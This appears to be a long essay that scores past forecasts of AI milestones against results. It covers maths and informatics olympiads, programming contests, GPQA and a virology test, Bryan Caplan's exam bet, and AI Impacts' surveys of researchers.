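Google DeepMind missed gold by one point in 2024. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved three others, including problem 6, which almost no human contestant managed. According to Epoch AI, AlphaProof's method on that problem was less impressive than the result. A human would prove general facts about the function in the question and build on them, whereas AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly until it had a long, tedious case-by-case proof. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders looks like this one. The two problems AlphaProof failed to solve were both in combinatorics,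 where contestants usually need less background knowledge and more original ideas.

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved problems 1 to 5 with general language models that wrote ordinary prose. Their scores exactly matched the gold cutoff, so losing one point would have meant silver. Dawn (2025) quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Google's score and calling its solutions "astonishing in many respects". OpenAI announced its own score. Both systems failed on problem 6, a combinatorics problem. Christiano's reader had described this result for the 2015 problems, but had pictured a specialised program.

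Five human contestants earned perfect scores in 2025, and Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* called a perfect score a milestone AI companies had yet to reach. RedNote's model dots-note-3.0 earned a perfect score in July 2026, and Huawei reported the same score for its system Celia, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. The companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had to answer within a time limit. RedNote said that nobody intervened during the test and that the olympiad's organisers received the solutions for grading.

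The 2026 problems were hard for people, and only seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) shows that the United Kingdom finished equal eighth of 117 countries, yet only one of its six members solved either problem 3 or problem 6, and that person solved both. The AI result extended beyond two companies. GMA News reports that the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and that all four scored a perfect 42 in this informal test.

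RedNote's winning model was the lightest of its family, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. Gold-level scores had also become cheap. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test in which the makers of the coding tool Cline ran eight models on the 2026 problems and had the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, scored 30 for about 12 cents, roughly a 140th of what Claude Fable 5 cost. It beat the gold cutoff by only one point in a single run, so a repeat could easily have fallen short.

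### Which forecasts came true

The July 2025 results met Christiano and Yudkowsky's terms, and Christiano confirmed this when the Manifold market resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute also counted them for the XPT.

The hardest problem, as Christiano's forecast defined it, remained unsolved by AI in both 2024 and 2025. Under the forecast's rule, problem 6 counted as the hardest unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case problem 3 did. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Without it, only the time limit would have kept Google DeepMind's system from meeting the forecast's conditions, to which Christiano had given a 4% chance. In 2025 the hardest problem was problem 6, the only one that neither company's system solved. The perfect scores of July 2026 included the hardest problem under any definition, but the forecast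 had ended with the 2025 contest.

The gold medals of 2025 did not settle the open-source question on Metaculus because they came from closed models. The community's estimate afterwards was 15 August 2026. DeepSeek's score of 30 suggests that both this estimate and the October 2024 median were about right. The Grand Challenge's stricter rule would also require the winning model to have been public already when the contest began. RedNote, for example, had only promised to release dots-note-3.0 "in the near future".

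### What one bit of evidence is worth

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit. The number comes from a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable two people thought an outcome was before it happened:

*0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2*

One bit is a factor of two, so an observer who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, a 67% probability that he is the better guide. An observer who had trusted Christiano nine times as much should still favour him, by nine to two, or 82%. If no AI had won, the ratio would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, roughly an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain much more because his statement was riskier.

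Even the factor of two is probably too high. One reader objected that neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Another pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, while people wanted to know whose overall view of AI was right. Christiano agreed that observers needn't double their trust in Yudkowsky, and moved the sentence that had suggested it to a footnote.

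The same arithmetic can express how surprised each forecaster should have been. The surprise in bits is

*log₂(1 ÷ probability given to the outcome)*

so an event with a probability of 50% carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of 25% carries two.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability of gold by 2025 | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 |
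| Christiano | 2021 | 8% | 3.6 |
| XPT domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | 16% | 2.6 |
| Manifold traders | shortly before the 2025 result | 45% | 1.2 |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought that an AI probably wouldn't win gold, but Yudkowsky's forecast was better, with a Brier score of 0.71 to Christiano's 0.85 (lower is better). On a logarithmic score, the XPT's experts beat its superforecasters by almost two bits, a wider gap than the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

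The bet was also a poor test of what the two men disagreed about. Christiano called it a test of his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. There was hardly any trend in olympiad scores to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in theorem proving, so a sudden jump there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where they invest a lot. Still, he thought losing would suggest that his forecast ranges were too narrow in general, and he had said it would raise his probability that transformative AI (AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution) would arrive by 2040. But he planned to change his mind less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

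### How much the 2025 medals revealed

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were weak evidence of new ability. The argument is based on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team. On his scale, 5 is very easy for an olympiad problem and 50 is "brutal". In 2025, the systems solved five problems, rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and failed the remaining one, rated 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower.

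AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. In 2024 AlphaProof solved one that Evan Chen rated 40. In May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the United States olympiad. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so a system slightly better than its predecessors and one much better would probably have earned the same score. Epoch AI's writer read the proofs and found little originality in them. Problem 3, the hardest that the systems solved, concerns functions satisfying a divisibility condition. Substituting prime numbers into the condition is an obvious step that soon leads toward a solution, and both systems took that route.

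However, Evan Chen's ratings describe difficulty for people, which can differ greatly from difficulty for a machine. Problem 1 had the lowest rating of the six. A human needs a single geometric insight, which Chen's solution states in one sentence, but the language models used paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion. No publicly available model solved the problem, so solving it was a real advance for AI, or at least relative to models that the public could test.

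Solving one problem rated 30 is also easier than solving five easier ones without a mistake. If a system has an 80% chance on each of five problems, and the chances are independent, it solves all five only

*0.8⁵ ≈ 33%*

of the time. At 95% per problem, this rises to 77%. The best public models were far from that level, since *MathArena* found that they earned slightly less than 40% of the points on the same 2025 problems. That is under 17 points, when bronze required 19. They scored this low even though, as Epoch AI notes, the testers let each model write 32 solutions and choose its own favourite. The medal-winning systems could submit only one solution per problem, and all five were free of logical gaps. Epoch AI accepts that this reliability was a real achievement, and an important one because computers can't automatically check proofs in ordinary prose.

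The people who followed the subject most closely had not considered the medal certain. Shortly before the result, the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45%, even though news of the 2024 silver medal had produced jumps of 20 and 30 points. It rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* makes this point in response to commentators who, one day before the announcement, had mocked the public models' scores, and it argues that people should revise their expectations.

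In Epoch AI's own preview, the same writer had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold if Google released its results. The writer expected less from language models, giving a 60% chance that one would solve three problems and a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or problem 6 or find a creative solution. Language models then solved five problems, including problem 3. Problem 3 was arguably unusually easy that year, but language models still did considerably better than the writer had expected.

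Epoch AI's argument is compatible with the surprise of the 2022 forecasters because they start from different dates. Epoch AI asks what the medals added to what people knew in June 2025, and concedes that they should change the mind of anyone who didn't know that AI could solve medium-difficulty olympiad problems. Nobody knew that in 2022. The table of surprises roughly shows when this changed, with 5.4 bits of surprise under the superforecasters' forecast and only 1.2 under the traders' forecast in July 2025. Most of the news arrived between those forecasts, with the 2024 silver medal and the language models that followed it.

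A different set of problems in 2025 could have changed which forecasts came true. If the set had included two hard combinatorics problems, as the 2024 set did, both systems might have solved only four problems and scored 28. The cutoff would also have been lower, so gold would have been possible but far from certain. If they had missed gold, Christiano's 8% and the superforecasters' 2.3% would both have looked sensible. But an unlucky set would have delayed the medal by only one year, because the perfect scores of 2026 would have won gold under any cutoff.

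## Programming contests and expert science questions

Far fewer forecasters predicted dates for AI milestones in programming contests and science exams than for the mathematics olympiad. The main exceptions are some small questions on Metaculus and Manifold, two expert surveys, and a bet between an economist and an AI researcher. Without a forecast to compare against, nobody can show that a milestone came early, even if it can seem that way.

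### From AlphaCode to the 2025 finals

Competitors in a programming contest typically get five to ten problems and about three hours. They send their programs to a server, which runs each one on hidden tests and reports whether it passed them all. A program must handle every unusual case and run quickly, so trying all possibilities usually fails.

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first AI system to compete at an ordinary contestant's level. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes how the system wrote a huge number of programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted a small selection. In simulations of ten contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3%, just below the median contestant.

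Its estimated Codeforces rating was 1238, higher than 72% of people who had competed in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suspect that this percentile is more flattering because strong programmers enter contests more often than weak ones. The ratings work much like Elo ratings in chess, where the chance of beating someone rated *d* points lower is

*1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

A lead of 400 points therefore means winning about 91% of the time.

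| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 1238 | 72nd |
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The ratings from GPT-4o onwards come from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI compared its models with a different group of contestants, which is why o1-preview has a slightly higher rating than AlphaCode but a lower percentile.

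GPT-4o did worse than AlphaCode even though it came out two years later. It was a general chatbot, while AlphaCode was a specialised system that could make up to a million attempts at a problem. Chatbots showed little sign of contest-level programming until September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train o1 to reason at length before answering. Contest problems suit this training because a computer can grade the answers. By February 2025 OpenAI had reported a rating of 2724 for an early version of o3. That model used some of the techniques human programmers use, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the output of a faster one.

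The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is harder than most Codeforces contests. Contestants have ten hours over two days to solve six problems, and about the top twelfth win gold, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). A model derived from o1, called o1-ioi, scored 213 points at the 2024 contest, short of the roughly 360 required for gold. It generated 10,000 programs per problem and used an elaborate method to choose the 50 it could submit. Choosing at random would have earned only 156 points.

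The same system passed the gold cutoff when it could submit all 10,000 programs, because many of its correct programs were very rare. Suppose a model solves part of a problem once in every 1,000 attempts. If it submits 50 programs at random, the chance that at least one is correct is

*1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%*

With 10,000 submissions, success is almost certain, so the 2024 system could often write a winning program but not identify it. OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems with the normal limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64. OpenAI used a much simpler selection method this time, submitting the 50 of 1,024 attempts at each problem that used the most computation.

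The Decoder reported that OpenAI's gold-level entry in 2025 kept to the same time and submission limits as human contestants. In October 2025, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues reached gold level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*). Their method again relied on making many attempts and selecting carefully among them.

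At the ICPC World Finals, only the top four teams win gold. OpenAI solved 11 of the 12 problems on the first submission for each and the hardest on the ninth, according to the OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that GPT-5 solved those 11, while an experimental model solved the last one, which no human team solved. GPT-5 alone therefore solved as many problems as the best human team.

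The AtCoder win in the article's title came in 2026, before that year's informatics olympiad. By 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100% on Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems. Gemini took about 24 minutes per test, at a cost of $5.31. Neither model can improve its score on these problems, though the benchmark isn't a live contest.

### Forecasts of the informatics medal

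In September 2022, seven months after AlphaCode, a Metaculus user opened the question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022). Only 41 people made a forecast. The community's final median was 28 November 2025, and Metaculus resolved the question as 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier. OpenAI published o3's score on the 2024 problems that month, so that score was apparently the basis for the resolution.

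If the question had required a live entry, the answer would have been August 2025, only about three months before the median forecast. Allowing 10,000 submissions would have made the answer September 2024, about 14 months before the median. Forecasters could already see o1's results when they made their final forecasts, so the median is weak evidence of what they expected in 2022.

Older forecasts come from the Manifold market *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, where traders bet on whether an AI would win gold before 2025. Its creator promised to follow Metaculus's resolution. The price was about 40% at some point after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. A trader later bought at 12%, and the price was 29% in September 2024. Metaculus dated the medal to February 2025, five weeks after the market's deadline. The lower prices were therefore better forecasts, with Brier scores of 0.01 for 12%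 and 0.16 for 40%.

These prices may reflect the views of very few people. One trader admitted causing a "huge spike" by betting heavily on a gold medal. The trader's main opponent had pointed out that GPT-4 was no better than its predecessor on Codeforces. The opponent also argued that AI had become superhuman only in closed games, where a program can generate endless training data by playing against itself, and that programming was different.

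Another trader replied that language models sometimes improve suddenly at particular tasks, which describes late 2024 well. The opponent had overlooked that a computer can score contest programs, as it can games, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. But the opponent had bet against a medal before 2025 and was right by only five weeks.

By February 2025, traders in a related prediction market put the chance of gold before 2026 at 87%. Between 2021 and 2023, nobody seems to have published a dated forecast for the ICPC World Finals, so there is no forecast from that period to compare with the perfect score in 2025.

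### The hardest programming problems

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) found a weakness that contest medals had hidden in the models of early 2025: they were good at problems that mainly required careful coding, but did badly when a solution needed a new idea. The benchmark takes new problems from Codeforces, the IOI and the ICPC to reduce the chance that models have seen the answers. A group of olympiad medallists reviewed the models' failed programs line by line. On a single attempt without tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

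The paper came out in June 2025, and within three months OpenAI had solved every problem at the ICPC finals. The two results are compatible because OpenAI combined several models, including one that was not public, and had more than one try at the hardest problem. Still, a reader who used the benchmark to judge what AI could do that year would have expected too little.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI specialists, superforecasters and the public, asked for forecasts of the best AI score on the benchmark's hard problems. It collected answers from 20 November to 20 December 2025, starting 11 weeks after the ICPC finals. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey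 closed. The question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, and GPT-5.2 reached the score predicted for 2030 about five years early.

A reader of the Institute's article pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so this apparently large error amounts to about three problems. The 14% forecast meant about two solved, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When LEAP asked the question, each of the four leading models had solved just one, and together they had solved three different problems. If a model had a 14% chance on each problem and its results were independent, it would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for a single model's result, but a more plausible one for the best result among the many models that laboratories test.

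Forecasts also varied widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, so some panelists made much better forecasts than the median expert.

Models have improved since then. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaderboard lists models by their ratings on the Codeforces scale, but doesn't show how many hard problems they can solve. In 2026, it listed GPT-5 at 2176 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887, compared with about 3800 for the best humans. By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would beat GPT-5 about 98% of the time. On the older and easier LiveCodeBench, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5% in September 2026. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) has stopped testing new models because scores no longer distinguish them.

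### Science questions that a web search cannot answer

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) came out in November 2023, when models were already close to expert level on MMLU. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers. Skilled people from other fields averaged 34%, even though they could use the web freely and typically spent more than half an hour on a question. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the right field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear errors they identified in retrospect.

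GPT-4 scored 39% at the time of release, only slightly better than the non-experts. Guessing at random earns 25%, so if a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

*k + 0.25 × (1 − k)*

On this simple model, GPT-4 knew about 19% of the answers, non-experts with the web 12%, and experts 53%.

Laboratories usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions that experts tended to get right and non-experts tended to get wrong. The test's creators reported a score of 81.3% for their experts, but this is too high because they had used those experts' answers to select the questions. OpenAI recruited its own experts, who scored 69.7%. In September 2024, o1 beat OpenAI's experts but did not reach 81.3%. By the end of that year the best model score was 87.7%, above both human scores, so models passed the experts between 10 and 13 months after the test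 came out.

GPQA did not exist in 2021 or 2022, so forecasts from those years could not include it. The earliest forecasts came from the Manifold market *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?*, whose creator gave GPT-4's 39% as the current score and set the target at 74%. According to one trader, the market probability was still about 50% five months before the deadline. By then, a version of Claude had scored 67.2% on the Diamond set using a majority vote among 32 attempts. The probability rose after OpenAI announced o1 and reached 85% in late November.

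A market price of 50% makes the outcome only mildly surprising, and some of the doubt was about whether anyone would run the test needed to settle the market. The 74% figure came from an extended version of the test, on which laboratories did not report results. One trader was about 95% sure that o1 with web search could beat the experts on that version, but put the chance that anyone would check at under 25%.

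The Metaculus question *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024) opened in March 2024. The community's final forecast of 87.6% almost exactly matched the result, but by then forecasters could have read the score in the news. A related question on the Diamond set shows 92.8% for 2025 and 98.1% for 2026. As on MMLU, the maximum of 100% leaves little room for a forecast to be too low.

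### The virology test

The clearest case of a late forecast in science is in biology. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which often requires practical knowledge. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most expected it to happen after 2030. The Institute then tested existing models with SecureBio, the test's developer, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, only months after the survey.

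o3 scored 43.8%, almost twice the average virologist's score, and beat 94% of individual experts on questions in their own fields. It matched the top team rather than outperforming it, but a slightly stricter threshold would hardly have closed the five-year gap between forecast and result.

Some of the forecasting error came from misjudging how good models already were. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist, and that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked above 75% of virologists. SecureBio published this comparison after the survey, so most participants probably did not know how well existing models performed, whereas forecasters on MATH and MMLU could look up the current record. Someone who believes that models are still well below an ordinary expert will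 expect them to need years to match a top team.

The same kinds of forecasters who underestimated language models' scores on a written test overestimated how much the models would help with practical laboratory work. In a randomised trial of laboratory skills, some participants could use only the internet and others could also use language models. The median virologist predicted results of 30% for the first group and 40% for the second, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the superforecasters were much closer, but they too overestimated the benefit of the models.

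### Bryan Caplan's midterms

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan reported that ChatGPT had earned a D on his latest labour economics midterm. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, offered to bet that this would change. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett wins if an AI earns an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029, with an A− counting as an A. Barnett chooses the model, Caplan grades its work as if it came from a student, and the model gets one try at each exam. Barnett paid the $500 stake in advance. If he thinks a grade is unfair, another economist can exclude that exam, and Caplan must replace it with an earlier one.

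Caplan argued from base rates, writing that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised and that he saw no good reason to treat AI as an exception. A reader replied that someone who always follows this rule will be right 95% of the time but will miss every important technology until its importance is obvious. Another reader was unsure about the bet because passing exams has little economic value, so companies might not train their models to do it.

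Barnett's side of the bet looked much better within three months, after GPT-4 came out. Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that the model scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan suspected that it had seen the answers on his blog during training, although people who knew the technology told him otherwise. He then gave it a new exam, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A.

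Two good results do not settle the bet, because it requires consistency. If a model has a probability *p* of getting an A on each exam, and the results are independent, its chance of at least five out of six is

*6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶*

This is 11% when *p* is 50%, 66% when *p* is 80%, and 89% when *p* is 90%. But Barnett did not have to rely on GPT-4 and could wait almost six years for a better model.

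Barnett noted in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won all 24 of his previously settled bets. In early 2025, traders on Manifold gave him a 7% chance of winning this one. The deadline is still more than two years away, but the quick reversal already counts against his forecast. It is harder to say how many years early the A grades came, because Caplan never gave a date by which he thought an AI would have an even chance of earning them.

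## What surveyed AI researchers expected

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) has asked thousands of published AI researchers when they expect AI to reach various milestones, using almost the same wording each time. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

### Who answered

For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. In October 2023, it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose address it could find. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

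A low response rate can bias a survey if people with unusual opinions are more likely to answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents $50 for about 16 minutes' work and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also compared a sample of respondents with a sample of people who had not replied. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely as average to take part, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The shortage of industry researchers may have made the forecasts less accurate, because those researchers are the most likely to know about unpublished results.

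People who had studied in Asia were also a little less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than other respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods concludes that an unbiased survey would probably have produced slightly earlier dates.

The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks. Each respondent saw four, chosen at random, so each task received about 250 estimates. As in 2016, a task counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so a first public demonstration in 2029 would be consistent with a median forecast of 2028.

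### How three answers become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at zero, rise to a peak and then tail off slowly. Suppose a respondent gives a task a 10% chance of being feasible within 5 years, a 50% chance within 10 and a 90% chance within 20. One gamma curve that fits these answers well gives the probability after *t* years as

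*1 − e⁻ˣ(1 + x + x²/2), where x = t ÷ 3.74*

This curve reaches 10% after 4.1 years, 50% after 10 years and 90% after 19.9 years.

AI Impacts then averages everyone's curves. For each year it takes the mean of all the respondents' probabilities, and the combined median is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. That can be much later than the median of a typical respondent. If 40% of respondents think something is almost impossible this century, the other 60% must give it an average probability of

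*0.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 83%*

before the combined forecast reaches 50%. At the other end of the curve, averaging has the opposite effect. If a fifth of respondents give an event a 50% chance by some year and everybody else gives it none, the combined forecast is 10%, although nobody gave that answer.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both depend on the analyst's judgement. For easy tasks, a gamma curve cannot represent the answer "AI can do this already", because it gives no probability to the past. Even if every respondent thought so, the combined date would fall after the survey.

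### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of the respondents receive fixed probabilities and name a year for each. The other half receive fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and give a probability for each. The second method tends to produce later forecasts, as it did for the top-forty song milestone in 2016.

The way the question is asked has a large effect on forecasts for the survey's most ambitious milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, respondents who named a year put the 50% mark 40 years away, but those who gave a probability of HLMI within 40 years had a median answer of only 30%. In 2023, the 50% mark was 17 years away (2040) for respondents who named a year and 34 years away (2057) for those who gave a probability.

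AI Impacts assigned respondents to the two versions at random, so differences between the groups cannot easily explain a 17-year gap. Seeing fixed years may lead respondents to think a long wait is reasonable, but Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate. They give both equal weight, which produces the published date of 2047. The choice of question alone could have moved that date by about a decade in either direction, which is a reason for caution in treating it as the considered opinion of AI researchers.

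### How the 2016 forecasts did

Levermore scored the 2016 survey's 32 tasks in early 2023, using the answers to the version that asked for years. The scoring grouped the tasks by how likely the researchers had thought each one was to be feasible by then, and added up the probabilities:

*4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% ≈ 9*

The researchers had therefore expected AI to do about nine of the tasks, and Levermore judged that it had done ten. Many of these judgements were debatable, and Levermore's 90% range for the true number was 7 to 15.

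The first version of the analysis gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.19. Readers then persuaded Levermore to change two judgements. Playing StarCraft II no longer counted as achieved, because DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not reliably the very best. Explaining a computer's moves in a game now counted as achieved, because ChatGPT could do it. These changes raised the score to 0.21.

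Levermore also tested whether the researchers' forecasts were generally too early or too late. If every predicted wait had been 1.5 times longer, the revised score would have been 0.26, and if every wait had been 1.5 times shorter, it would have been 0.29. Both are worse than the actual score, and the first version gave a similar result. By this measure, researchers in 2016 did not systematically underestimate AI.

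The researchers' score of 0.21 was only slightly better than the score of about 0.22 they would have received by giving each of the 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which also adds up to nine expected successes. They were roughly right about how many tasks AI would do, but their opinions about *which* tasks hardly improved the score. Levermore views the forecasts more favourably, noting that shuffling them among the tasks gave a much worse score of 0.31. Levermore's method also rounded most probabilities down, which probably made the forecasts somewhat less accurate.

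AI had done four of the eight tasks whose median dates fell within the period that Levermore scored. The other four were three computer-game tasks and folding laundry. AI had also already done six of the 24 tasks with later medians, all involving language, code, sound or video. Forecasts that were too early roughly balanced those that were too late.

Some of the tasks counted as failures may have been feasible. The researchers gave a 90% chance that AI would by then be able to beat the best humans at Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. No AI had done so, but Levermore thinks this is mostly because no large laboratory seriously tried. The number of feasible tasks was therefore probably higher than ten, and the researchers were probably somewhat more cautious than the score suggests.

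Small changes in judgement also matter with so few tasks. Levermore had decided that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade, partly because a teacher had given two ChatGPT essays no more than 9 out of 20. Several readers disagreed. The researchers' rounded forecast for this task was 10%, so counting it as done raises the Brier score by

*(0.9² − 0.1²) ÷ 32 = 0.025*

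When Levermore recalculated the score with the essay included, it rose to 0.24, almost as bad as answering 50% to everything.

### The objection from 2022

One reader who had been doing a similar analysis agreed that the 2016 researchers had done well, but suspected they had been lucky. The reader found that researchers in the 2022 survey still put several tasks about five years away. ChatGPT could do some of these within months of the survey, and AI had clearly done at least one before the survey came out. If researchers understood how AI was progressing, their forecasts should have improved as the events got closer.

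Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a combined forecast of around 2027 for AI writing short, readable Python programs, such as one that sorts a list. Levermore counted this as already done because of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. But the question's wording was disputed, because it supposed that the AI would have only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, whereas Codex had seen many sorting programs in training. Researchers who read the question strictly could reasonably have given a later date.

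Levermore replied that some of the 2022 forecasts had at least moved in the right direction. The median wait for a top-forty song had fallen from ten years to about five, and the wait for good answers to open-ended factual questions from ten years to about three. But most of that drop was due to the six years that had passed since the earlier forecasts. The expected date for the song had moved later, from 2026 to about 2027, and the date for the factual questions had moved only about a year earlier, from 2026 to 2025.

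The gamma curve always puts the date in the future, which explains a little of this problem but not a gap of five years. A more likely reason is that respondents gave quick answers on four randomly chosen tasks, and a specialist in computer vision might not have known what the latest language models could do. Hypermind's forecasters, by contrast, could see the current record next to each question.

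### Nine tasks from the 2023 list

The table compares the dates researchers gave in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with those given in 2016 for nine tasks in language, coding and music. The two sets are not exactly comparable, because the 2016 dates come only from people who named a year, while the 2023 dates combine both versions of the question.

| Task | 2016 median | Done by February 2023, according to Levermore | 2023 median |
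|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | yes | about 2025 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with web access | 2026 | yes | by 2028 |
| Write a high-grade history essay | 2023 | no | by 2028 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | no | by 2028 |
| Imitate a new song by a particular artist | 2026 | no | by 2028 |
| Build a website that takes payments | not asked | – | by 2028 |
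| Fine-tune a language model | not asked | – | by 2028 |
| Write a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | no | by 2033 |
| Find and patch a security flaw | not asked | – | by 2033 |

AI has clearly reached the first two milestones. Models that solve every problem at the ICPC World Finals can write a sorting program. Factual questions that are easy to answer with a search engine should be easier than the virology test on which o3 beat most experts in April 2025.

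The essay task was probably feasible before the 2023 survey began. GPT-4 had earned A grades on two of Caplan's economics midterms that spring, weeks after Levermore's scoring. The match is close but not exact, because the survey asked for a history essay that could also pass plagiarism detectors. Translation was already borderline. Levermore asked three bilingual friends and judged that AI fell short, while another reader tried ChatGPT and decided it was good enough.

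AI Impacts added the three technical tasks in 2023 to cover work with more economic value. One was to build a payment site from a set of specifications without further human help, including the pages customers see, the server behind them and secure payment. Another was to fine-tune an open-source language model, which meant downloading it and training it further until its score on a chosen benchmark improved. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves, can now do both, so these two tasks arrived a couple of years before 2028.

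The security task, finding and fixing a flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users, was a bigger surprise. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists the tasks in order of their expected dates, and this was the last one researchers expected within ten years. In August 2025, automated systems found and patched real flaws in open-source projects at the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. If those projects had enough users, AI reached this milestone several years before the median forecast date.

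The music tasks are harder to judge. One requires only that a song be good enough to reach the Top 40. A song that charted would meet that standard, but one that didn't might still be good enough, since listeners may avoid a song because an AI made it. The imitation task needs a listening test with people who know the artist's work well.

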